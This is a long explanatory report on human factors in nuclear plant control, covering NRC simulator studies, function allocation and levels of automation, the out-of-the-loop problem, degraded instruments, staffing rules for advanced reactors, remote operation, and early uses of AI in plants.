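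The NRC study *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of equipment directly. It tested 48 former operators in pairs, with an experimenter acting as their supervisor. Fifteen pairs used a full-size simulator with conventional panels, and nine used a smaller one with touchscreens. All followed an emergency procedure that required them to check readings, detect changes and operate controls. The researchers asked how hard the work felt, recorded brain and heart activity, and counted communication errors and requests for help.

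The researchers expected the full-size simulator to be more demanding because it involved extra steps and more panels. They also expected task type to affect operators in similar ways on both simulators. They concluded that results from digital simulators can be applied to conventional control rooms under some conditions.

That is useful for the NRC, which can run experiments more cheaply on a small simulator, but it does not settle which equipment is safer. The two simulators represented different plants and used slightly different procedures, and the operators at the conventional panels were on average nearly ten years older. The touchscreens displayed pictures of conventional instruments, so the experiment did not test displays that make use of a computer's capabilities. An earlier experiment in the same series, with students, had found possible drawbacks of touchscreens themselves, such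 as more reaching and a different feel from physical controls.

The NRC's experiments also suggest that noticing changes is hard work even when people know what to watch for. In the first experiments, detection was the most demanding of the three types of task. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a later study by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, compared two levels of automation and found that detection was again the most mentally demanding task at the lower level.

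## What happens to operators when automation does more of the work?

A computer that displays a reading can often act on it too, so engineers who replace old control panels must decide how much work to leave to the crew. This is part of function allocation, which means assigning tasks to people, automation, both, or the plant's physics.

### Lists and levels

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines as better at reacting fast, repeating a routine, calculating and doing several things at once. Engineers could start by comparing each task with the two lists and giving it to the better performer.

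In 1983 the NRC published two reports that tried to make the choice of what to automate more systematic. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson and colleagues, 2025), an NRC review of such methods, explains that one of them begins with two questions: must the system be completely automatic, for instance for safety, and can engineers achieve that? Dickerson's slides of the same title show what follows from the answers. If both are yes, the system runs by itself. If full automation is necessary but not achievable, engineers automate as much as they can. If it isn't necessary, they first work out which tasks people must do, and can then automate all the remaining tasks, only those that machines do best, or none.

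To choose well, designers would need to know how reliably people perform each task in that plant. Harold Price, who co-wrote both reports, warned in 1985 that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning quote him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and think he was right.

The methods published since then have not solved the problem. Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. About 39 per cent of these were clearly qualitative, meaning they described ways to divide the work but did not use measurements to choose between them. Another 27 per cent mixed descriptions with measurements, and 24 per cent were quantitative. The quantitative methods were not significantly newer.

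Another approach is to ask how much of a task a machine should do. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea robots at MIT, described ten levels of automation, starting with a person doing everything. At level 4 the computer recommends an action, at level 5 it carries out the action if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to object. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving the operator. Sheridan and two colleagues later added that a machine can help at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and manual at the next.

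Some users have found fixed levels of automation too rigid. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 US aviation report on airlines that had based their policies on an ordered set of levels. With experience, the airlines concluded that no such order existed, because pilots can use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning have seen the same difficulty in process plants, where many automatic controllers and protective devices operate at once.

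### Who should handle a burst tube?

Dickerson and colleagues use a burst steam generator tube as an example. The reactor usually trips automatically, and if it doesn't, an operator trips it. The operator then isolates the damaged generator by stopping its main feedwater, closing its steam isolation valve and several smaller valves, and redirecting the auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation of water helps cool the core.

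A fixed list of tasks for operators and tasks for machines fits a steam generator tube rupture badly. Tripping the reactor belongs to the machine because it is faster, but the operator must be able to do it too. Natural circulation belongs to neither. Isolating the leaking generator consists of written steps in quick succession, which suits a machine, but it also requires knowing which generator is leaking. Without the usual radiation readings, half of the crews in the Halden tube-rupture tests took too long to isolate it. An automatic system that relied on the same readings might do nothing, or isolate a healthy generator. Whether an operator or a machine would do better therefore depends partly on which instruments are working.

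The list also treats tasks as if they were separate. If a computer isolates the generator, the operator no longer has to work the valves but has to check that the computer chose the right generator and that every valve closed. An operator who carries out the steps by hand learns much of this while doing them.

One answer is to let the division of tasks change as the work changes. In one method that Dickerson and colleagues describe, a robot and a person assemble a device together. If the person slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more of the tasks until the person recovers. In a control room, a computer could isolate the steam generator when the crew was overloaded and otherwise leave the job to the crew. Most of the papers in the review favoured letting the operator decide when to hand over, partly to avoid surprises, but this gives a busy operator another decision to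 make. An automatic trigger avoids this, but it may change who is responsible for a valve at a critical moment.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, probably the best-known argument that automation can make an operator's job harder. Bainbridge describes designers who see people as unreliable and try to replace them. But designers also make mistakes, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator has to do the remaining tasks, whether or not people are good at them.

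When automation does more of the work, much of the operator's remaining job is to watch it and take over if it goes wrong. Bainbridge gave two reasons why people are bad at this monitoring. They cannot keep their attention for long on a display where little happens. And if a computer decides faster than a person, or from more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

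Taking over from automation is also difficult. Manual skill and knowledge of how to handle unusual conditions fade without practice, so an expert who has only monitored the system for years may no longer be an expert. The operator also needs to understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Automation can hide the start of a fault. If a steam generator is slowly losing water, its controller keeps opening the feedwater valve to compensate, and the water level may not fall until the valve is fully open. By then the fault is serious, and the operator has to take control with little warning.

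People who only watch automation lose the awareness and skill they need when they must take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The last irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most reliable automation may require the most operator training, because operators get so few chances to practise.

The first premise, that operators get the tasks left over after automation, is mainly an observation about how designers work. It fits how they divided the work in 1970s plants.

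The premise about attention has been the easiest to test. Since the 1940s, laboratory experiments have found that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. This decline matters less in the Canadian control rooms that researchers observed, where operators had more to interpret on ordinary shifts, than it would in a plant where they had almost nothing to interpret.

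There is less evidence about how skill fades in nuclear crews. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, cites research in which training in manual operation significantly improved recovery from a loss of automation. That finding doesn't show how quickly crews lose a skill they don't use.

The same report describes crews who were learning to use computerised emergency procedures. The computer gathered the readings, worked through the logic of each step and kept track of the crew's place, so one or two people could carry out a procedure that had previously needed three. This left the shift supervisor free to plan and diagnose. When the researchers made the system fail during a simulated emergency, three people went back to the paper procedures and coped well. But these crews were new to the computer and already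 familiar with paper. Crews who had come to depend on the computer, as in Bainbridge's argument, would be a much harder test of whether people can cope when it fails.

Bainbridge's paper suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, where that isn't practical, giving them regular simulator practice. Dickerson and colleagues mention a similar practice in airport security, where baggage screeners get test items mixed in with real bags so that they can still spot very rare threats.

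### Do people cope worse when more automation fails?

Suppose one computer only diagnoses a burst tube, while another also decides what to do and closes the valves. The second should save the crew more work when it works properly. But if it fails, its crew may be less ready to take over than a crew that had been choosing the actions all along. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

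Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discuss the evidence in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). Three of them had worked on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, or if it covered a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

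Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, and then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that each increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 means that each increase lowered it. These were the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
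| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation improved routine work and worsened performance after a breakdown. The effect on workload fell just short of statistical significance. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in the other four.

The ranking method is crude. The researchers treated two systems as equal if an experiment found no statistically significant difference between them, so they could miss a real effect when the experiment was small. They chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

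They also looked at six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions, because choosing helps them stay aware of what is happening. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments tested a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two values.

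Dickerson and colleagues found that papers on function allocation overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, around levels 5 and 6, where the computer chooses an action and then either waits for the operator's approval or gives the operator a chance to intervene. If the boundary in the meta-analysis is real, a crew that only approves the computer's choices may have lost some of the benefit of choosing. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks. The number of papers recommending moderate automation therefore isn't strong evidence that it works.

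Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents on a 2019 list, 58 per cent involved people who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. But such a list can't show how often the same automation prevented accidents.

### The test with licensed crews

Jamieson and Skraaning, who had both worked on the Halden tests of ecological displays, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies in real control rooms. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One tested military personnel on work outside their expertise, and more automation made their routine performance worse. Another tested experienced air traffic controllers and found no effect on any measure. A third found that airline pilots did better with more automation, but it did not measure what happened after a breakdown. So there was almost no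 evidence of the effect among experts, largely because so few experiments had tested for it in them.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about level-of-automation modelling grew out of their own simulator work. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, lists studies from 1997 to 2004, most of them at Halden.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using expert operators and a full-scope simulator. Wickens and colleagues describe the experiment in their criticism of it. Crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief equipment, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. To measure how crews coped with failure, the researchers used a fault in which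 a valve did not close.

The crews handled the stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation. By the researchers' measure, situation awareness improved as automation increased. In an earlier article, which probably summarises the same experiment, they called the effect on awareness large. But the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports less weight because the problems did not show up in performance, and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

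Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation did not. A procedure system that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were at that moment, but not what the readings were.
- The operators' own reports supported the effect, and the researchers had played them down.
- Eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference.
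- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They corrected what they saw as a misrepresentation of their work, answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The first objection is the most serious, because Bainbridge worried mainly about people having to take over when automation fails, and these crews never had to. The experiment did test a related worry, that crews who leave a procedure to the computer will be slow to deal with a fault in the plant itself. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of task.

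The second objection is also a good one. The operators at Three Mile Island could have scored high on a questionnaire about importance because they knew that the pressurizer level was important, but they misunderstood what it meant.

With eight crews, at least six would do worse with high automation about one time in seven by chance alone, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. However, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about licensed operators, and those who recommend the model for control rooms should show that it works there. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

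A crew may report feeling less involved and still manage a fault because the procedure system is helping them. Feeling less involved would matter more if that system stopped working during the fault.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the valve is partly about what "automation failure" means. In most of the older experiments, it meant that the machine stopped working or gave wrong advice, and a person had to notice and take over. Skraaning and Jamieson later proposed a broader classification of the ways automation can fail, to help researchers design more realistic experiments. It prompted 15 published commentaries. One commentator thought it was a useful guide for future research, but that some of its definitions overlapped and it didn't make clear which problems caused which.

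In the steam generator example, the controller works as designed even though the feedwater valve is broken, so under a narrow definition only the valve has failed. A broader definition also counts this as an automation failure, because the system doesn't alert anyone that its commands have no effect.

The narrow definition makes experiments easier to compare, since a complete breakdown is the same kind of event in any laboratory. The broader one is closer to what operators face, but it covers such different problems that researchers can't expect one rule to predict how people respond to all of them. For example, a crew may notice a blank screen at once but take an hour to realise that a working controller is acting on a false reading.

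### Showing what the automation is doing

If operators lose track because they can't see what the automation is doing, a better display might help without giving work back to them. This is the idea behind automation transparency. Dickerson and colleagues describe one framework in which a person needs to know what an automatic agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. For the broken valve, a display might show that the controller has signalled the valve to open to 80 per cent because the level is low, but that the flow has not increased.

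Slides from NASA present transparency as a possible "free lunch". According to the slides, more automation brings bigger benefits when it works and bigger problems when it fails, but the problems come from lost awareness, which transparency restores. If each step is right, designers could keep the benefits and avoid many of the problems.

The weakest step is probably the link between awareness and performance after a failure. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, the idea that poor awareness causes operators to take over slowly is still a theory. Even if it is correct, operators need time to read the extra information and may ignore it when they are busy.

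Many studies of transparency also involve a different kind of work. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews this research, and in six of the studies it covers (35 per cent), the automation made proposals and people responded to them. For example, some participants chose between plans for sending unmanned vehicles to defend a base, and others accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. People doing such work have a reason to look at the computer's explanation of each proposal. A feedwater controller makes constant small adjustments without needing approval, so its operator has much less reason to look.

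A status display can also be wrong. The NRC report describes a plant where an indicator showed a power supply for the digital feedwater controls as healthy when it could no longer carry the full load. When a second supply failed, the main feedwater pumps tripped and the reactor shut down on low water level. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had misled the operators in a similar way.

### When the instruments are wrong

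Both operators and automatic controllers depend on sensors, software and communication networks. The NRC calls these systems "degraded" when they have lost any of their functions, from a single minor one to all of them. Much of the research in its report is older than the publication date suggests, because the report updates one from 2010. Over five years from 1994, American plants filed 385 event reports involving digital instruments or controls, about 8 per cent of the total.

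In one event, the computer that ran a plant's overhead alarms froze, and the crew did not notice for more than an hour. An operator then saw an alarm on a separate printer and realised that the matching tile had not lit up. Investigators found that a particular keyboard entry could freeze the system if a switch was in the wrong position. The crew had no procedure for losing the alarms and no training in checking that they worked.

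A delay in updating a display can be as misleading as a wrong reading. At a chemical plant, an overloaded control computer stopped updating its screens. The operators kept adjusting valves and waiting for a response, until some valves were fully open or fully closed. Their adjustments made the original disturbance worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

Researchers at Halden studied how two crews coped with missing or false readings during simulated accidents. Each crew went through five scenarios, four of them with instrument faults, and the crews noticed the faults in most of those. Usually someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other instruments. Sometimes an operator found the fault by opening a valve and seeing that the reading did not change as it should have. When crews missed the fault, they had trouble understanding the accident as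 a whole, and bad readings sometimes led them to the wrong procedure. Two crews are too few for statistics, but the study shows that professionals need a second source of information, and someone willing to question the first, to catch such faults.

That second source is easy to lose in a computerised display. Suppose a tank has separate sensors for its level, inflow and outflow. If the level sensor drifts upward while the two flows stay equal, an operator can see that the readings are inconsistent. But if the designer saves money by leaving out the inflow sensor, and the computer calculates inflow from the other two readings, the same drift produces a higher calculated inflow. The display then shows a false inflow that matches the false level, so the operator sees no inconsistency.

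Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson tested this problem with 44 college students and a simulated pasteuriser. The students used either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of the pipes and instruments, with a full or a minimal set of sensors. The group with the ecological display and all the sensors diagnosed faults best, and the group with the same display and few sensors did worst. In every group except the best, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct. An ecological display can expose a bad sensor only if the plant has enough independent measurements to check its reading against. This explanation doesn't depend on the students' inexperience, although students learning a simple simulation are a poor stand-in for licensed operators.

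The NRC's researchers also examined a digital feedwater system at a working plant. They took one valve controller, considered 22 ways in which its inputs, outputs or power could fail at full power, and traced what the operators would see:

| Does automatic control continue? | Number of faults | What the control room shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | Nothing |
| Yes | 9 | Some sign of a fault |
| No, an operator must take over | 5 | Information on a display, but no alarm |

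The eight hidden faults do no immediate harm but can make a later fault worse. The five in the last row require the kind of takeover Bainbridge described. The automation has stopped, and unless an operator happens to look at the right display and takes control, the water level may move out of range and trip the reactor. The researchers recommended an alarm for any loss of automatic control, which is much simpler than most proposals for transparency.

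Another fault creates the opposite problem. The level signal that feeds the controller's display drops to zero, but the controller doesn't use that signal and keeps the water at the right level. An operator who believes the display might add water, overfill the steam generator and trip the reactor. The researchers thought this unlikely because other instruments would show the true level, but the operator would have to check them before taking over.

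## What do people do at a reactor designed to run itself?

When a feedwater controller fails at a conventional plant, someone has to take over because the reactor needs a steady supply of pumped water. Designers of many newer reactors want to remove that need with passive safety features, which use gravity, natural circulation or stored pressure instead of pumps. Older plants have a few of these, such as control rods that drop into the core and pressurised tanks that empty into a leaking loop. A passive design relies mainly on such features during an accident.

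Small size also helps. A microreactor usually produces no more than 20 megawatts of heat. Its decay heat just after shutdown would be about 1.4 megawatts at most, compared with 70 for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. In some designs, that is little enough to escape through the walls of the reactor vessel.

Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, expect operators of advanced reactors to do little by hand in normal running and mostly to monitor, diagnose problems and deal with exceptions. They also expect operators to have fewer sounds and vibrations to go by, and so to depend on the displays. Some developers want one crew to run several reactors, or to work from another site.

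### Two people or four?

The NRC's older rules require a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at a plant. Companies designing passive plants expected to need fewer, but nobody had built such a plant, so researchers tested the idea in simulators. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) reports on eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland.

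Four crews used Loviisa's conventional panels. The other four used a compact, computerised control room at Halden, with more automation and a shared overview display. Both simulators ran a model of the Loviisa plant, but the researchers slowed some physical processes in the Halden version to imitate a passive design.

A normal crew had four people: a reactor operator, an operator for the rest of the plant, a supervisor and a technician who also held an operator's licence. The minimum crew was three at the conventional plant and two at the advanced one, where one operator also served as supervisor.

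Each crew dealt with five emergencies, which took between one and two and a half hours. A burst steam generator tube, a loss of feedwater and a loss of outside power had clear symptoms and matching procedures. A leak into a connected system and an overfilled steam generator were harder, with hidden or misleading symptoms. The researchers paused the simulator at intervals to question the crews about the plant and their workload.

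| | Conventional plant | Advanced plant |
|---|---|---|
| Crew size that performed better | Four | Two |
| Crew size with better situation awareness | Four | Two |
| Workload | Lower | Higher |
| Teamwork | Worse and less steady | Better and steadier |

Crews at the advanced plant also performed better overall, although they said the unfamiliar automation made extra work. The larger crews did better at cooling and stabilising the plant. The smaller crews had more to do and dropped tasks they thought were not critical, but completed the critical ones about as well. The operators who doubled as supervisors had by far the highest workload and worried about working effectively under such stress.

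Hallbert and colleagues concluded that staffing should depend on the design of the plant, and that designers should test each proposed crew size with real crews. This is sensible, but the study is weak evidence that two people are enough. Each plant had four crews and tested two crew sizes, so there were probably only two crews of each size, and one unusually good crew could have changed the result. The advanced plant also differed from the conventional one in layout, automation and speed, so the researchers could not separate the effects of each. All the exercises were emergencies, so they could not show how two people would manage on a long quiet shift, or if one of them fell ill.

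### A rule for two kinds of plant

Under the older licensing rules, a company that wants a smaller crew has to ask for an exemption. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations instead lets a company propose its own staffing and support it with analysis (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026). This optional rule took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

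Part 53 divides plants into two classes, which eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines. (The eCFR is the US government's online collection of federal regulations.) A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with an accident without human help. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must meet five conditions in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

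- It meets the safety limits for accidents without relying on human action.
- Its risk assessment reaches acceptable results without relying on human action.
- Its function allocation leaves no required safety function to a person.
- Credible human errors cannot disable its safety features, and equipment failures do not create a need for someone to operate them by hand.
- Its extra layers of protection are adequate without any important human action.

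The condition about human errors is the most demanding. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island would have failed it, because the operators were able to cut back emergency injection when the core needed it. A plant can meet the condition by relying on physical processes that nobody can switch off, or by protecting its equipment from interference.

The classes lead to different requirements for the people who work there:

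| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| What the staffing plan must describe | How the number, positions and qualifications of operators will keep the plant safe, supported by human factors analysis | How there will be enough operators to monitor the reactor continually, with someone always responsible |
| Licence | For each operator or senior operator | A general licence for anyone employed in the job |
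| Training and examinations | NRC-approved programmes for licensing operators | The company's own programme, with NRC approval |

Unusually, nobody applies for the general licence. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, people receive it by taking a job that may involve the reactor's controls, and the NRC can suspend it. They must still qualify under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, which requires practice at the controls of the plant or a simulator, an initial examination and regular re-examination. Anyone who fails a re-examination must stop the work until they have retrained and passed. Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino (2025) note in *Human-System Interaction in NRC's Risk-Informed Framework for Advanced Reactors* that the draft rule had no medical fitness requirements for these operators.

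### Why a self-reliant plant still has operators

Both kinds of plant must apply current human factors principles wherever people's work supports safety. Several detailed requirements in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* address problems from Three Mile Island. For example, where relief valves matter to safety, the display must show directly whether they are open or closed. The plant must also automatically show which safety systems someone has bypassed, a function similar to that of the panel the NRC once decided not to require at existing plants.

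Licensed operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from their location, which the rule does not require to be on the site. Every staffing plan must also explain how operators can reach someone with engineering expertise if their procedures and training don't cover a situation. This requirement continues the idea of the technical advisor, a role introduced after 1979.

CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, which reproduces another section of the rule, lists what operators at a self-reliant plant must be able to do: interpret plant data, evaluate emergency conditions, decide whether equipment is fit for use, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. Green and colleagues add that people still matter at such plants because they may need to back up the automation or correct a system that is set up wrongly, and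 because they can do harm by taking an inappropriate action.

Operators also have one power that the safety analysis doesn't rely on. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* lets a generally licensed operator approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency, if the action is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted alternative that would protect them equally well is obvious. This is a reasonable last resort, but operators would need it in the sort of situation the designers had not expected. An operator who rarely intervenes may find it hard to keep the knowledge needed to make that decision, which is the out-of-the-loop problem again.

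The same section lets a plant change its output automatically to follow grid demand. Normally, a licensed operator has to monitor the plant while anyone uses equipment that could affect the reactor's power. This requirement does not apply when the plant is following demand, as long as an automatic system or an operator can immediately refuse an unsafe request. A self-reliant plant still needs enough staff to monitor its reactors continually.

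A plant qualifies for the classification if analysts find no credible error that could disable its safety features. The main weakness of this test is that analysts can consider only the errors they think of. Green and colleagues note that traditional methods of function allocation may not suit these plants, and that the NRC needs new ways to assess how well a design withstands human error. They also found that the industry uses "passive" and "inherent" inconsistently, so a reviewer can't accept either label without checking how the feature works.

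### The proposal for microreactors

The proposed Part 57 would go further for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC (2026) announced the proposal on 24 April 2026 and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, published it on 1 May. Pillsbury says the rule could reduce licensing to 6 to 12 months for designs that meet its entry criteria. Public comments were due by 15 June, and in July Morrow and Hughes Green still described the rule as under development.

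According to the NRC's summary, the proposal includes remote and autonomous operation, and changes to staffing and qualifications to reflect a smaller role for operators. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. The NRC would also focus its safety review on the worst imaginable accident instead of a wide range of events.

If even the worst accident would do little harm outside the site, the number of operators matters much less to the public, but the entry criteria become very important. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that these criteria and the assumptions about remote and autonomous operation will determine whether the rule matches regulation to risk or just creates new disputes about where to draw the line. The NRC seems to have considered these matters unsettled too, since Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework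 for Microreactors* lists both among the topics on which the agency asked specific questions.

A storm, a faulty software update or a broken network could affect many reactors in a fleet at once, so an operator who can easily deal with one reactor might then have ten that need attention. A review of a single reactor could miss this problem.

### Controlling a reactor from somewhere else

NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists a letter on remote operation, published in April, and one on autonomous operation, published in May. A third, on function allocation, had no publication date at the end of August. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the letter on remote operation identifies the main human factors problems so that the NRC can write guidance. The letter on autonomous operation is more preliminary. It defines the terms and discusses whether more autonomous plants would require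 new guidance for reviewers.

In an earlier conference paper from the same research, *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues explain many of the problems. They define remote operation as command and control from outside the reactor site, which excludes an off-site centre that only watches plant data. The distinction can become unclear, however, if the centre's staff recommend testing a valve or a supervisor there tells the local crew to raise power.

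The researchers consider two types of remote operation. One keeps a full control room at the reactor, with people who can take over. The other has no local control room, though it may have a shutdown panel, and staff may travel to the site only when needed.

A local crew can back up the remote operators, but the two groups then have to hand over control. They must agree on what state the reactor is in and who is controlling it. Even small differences between their displays, such as in colours or terminology, could lead them to understand the plant's state differently. A reactor without a local crew avoids this handover, but may have nobody nearby to look at a suspicious valve.

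Much of the evidence comes from other industries, because nuclear power has little experience of remote operation. Studies of remote air traffic control and shipping found that people had serious difficulty handling several locations at once. In shipping, remote piloting was typical in open water, while skilled crews on board handled the crowded waters near shore. A shipping company knows when a vessel will reach port, but a reactor fault could happen when no local crew is ready. The comparison therefore supports remote control in routine conditions more than in emergencies.

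The most obvious danger of remote operation is a lost connection. When the paper appeared, the NRC staff had not decided whether a safety analysis could rely on actions by remote operators. This matters less for a self-reliant plant, whose safety analysis relies on no human action. Designers could also make a reactor shut down whenever it loses contact, but an unreliable network would then cause unnecessary shutdowns.

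Autonomy is a separate question from distance. Hughes Green and colleagues use the word for a system's ability to achieve something without direct human action, whether through software or physics. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation therefore has some autonomy even without a computer. Morrow and Hughes Green point out that a highly autonomous plant raises very different human factors problems if its operators may still need to intervene in unexpected conditions than if they can only shut it down. In the first case, they have to understand what the automation is doing and where its limits are.

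How much autonomy the new plants will have is still uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* surveys plans ranging from high automation to fully autonomous operation. It does not settle whether current guidance is adequate, which later reports may address. An earlier NRC review of eight small reactor designs listed autonomous and remote operation as open problems, along with staffing, displays and identifying important human actions.

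### The case for fewer operators

Developers have economic as well as technical reasons for wanting small crews. Small reactors could replace fossil fuels at mines and in isolated communities, where fuel is expensive to deliver. *Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors* argues that the cost of stationing highly trained people there would make the reactors uneconomic. A large plant can spread its operators' wages over far more electricity.

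The technical argument for having fewer operators at these plants is that passive features leave them little to do in an accident. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, in its comments on the study by Blackett and colleagues, notes that no reliable operating experience yet supports the assumption that fewer are needed.

Recent start-ups in the United States have not filled this gap. TRTR (2026), the newsletter of an organisation for research reactors, reports that four privately developed microreactors had sustained a chain reaction by 4 July 2026 and a fifth did so soon afterwards, all at "zero power", meaning that they produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm calculations about the core, but it cannot show how many people the plant needs for months of operation and maintenance. Another microreactor, MARVEL, was still under construction at Idaho National Laboratory in April 2026,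 when Oncken and Eggers (2026) presented their assessment, *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor*.

The two sides are partly discussing different things, accidents and daily work. Engineers can test whether a reactor cools itself without waiting for years of operation, and a successful test is good evidence that the reactor needs few people in an accident. Daily work is harder to predict. Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström (2026), in *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors*, list reduced staffing, remote personnel and managing several plants centrally among the practical difficulties. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) supported the proposed Part 53 but wanted the NRC to keep its existing human factors rules as a minimum.

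The lack of experience is a good reason to start with more people than the design is supposed to need and reduce the number as evidence comes in, though it does not show that small crews are unsafe. Developers would lose some of their expected savings at the first few plants, but they would get the data they lack.

### Where AI is already in use

AI could reduce the work further, and some tools are already in use. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Bye, a researcher at Halden, classifies them by whether they can affect the plant directly in real time. Everything that can do so, including the operators, belongs to what he calls the control loop. So far, most AI in nuclear plants is outside it:

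| Use of AI | Status in 2026 | In the control loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the condition of equipment | In use | No |
| Searching and sorting reports of past events | In use | No |
| Defending against cyberattacks | In use | Not directly |
| Adjusting a reactor's power | Tested on a research reactor | Yes |
| Filtering alarms and suggesting diagnoses | Proposed | Yes |
| Running a whole plant | Speculative | Yes |

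The same tool can become part of the loop if people use it differently. A language model that searches old event reports for an engineer has no immediate effect on the plant. Bye thinks that if it advises operators during an emergency, regulators should treat it like any other control-room adviser.

The power adjustment took place at PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. According to Idaho National Laboratory, researchers first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with an automatic control system, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) also reported in July that the demonstration linked computers in Idaho and Virginia to the reactor in Indiana. The demonstration shows that such control is possible, but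 PUR-1 has far less decay heat to remove than a commercial plant.

### Making AI safe with other systems

PUR-1's own safety systems kept full control throughout the test, an example of what Bye calls putting the safety claim on the traditional systems and not on the AI. Engineers limit the controller's inputs and outputs, test it for its intended job, and rely on separate equipment to shut the reactor down if something goes wrong. Bye does not think the shutdown equipment is ready for AI.

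The quality of the AI controller still matters. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the controller pushes the reactor to a safety limit once a year, the reactor will pass that limit without shutting down about once in 10,000 years. If the controller does this ten times a year, that will happen about once in 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, which may be wrong if both use the same faulty sensor.

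An AI adviser is harder to confine because its advice reaches the plant through a person. The adviser may have no connection to the emergency pumps, but an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis could turn them off, as the Three Mile Island crew did. A separate safety system can reliably protect against bad advice only if operators cannot easily defeat it. Plants designed to run themselves have to meet that condition anyway, so they may be safer places than older plants to introduce AI advisers.

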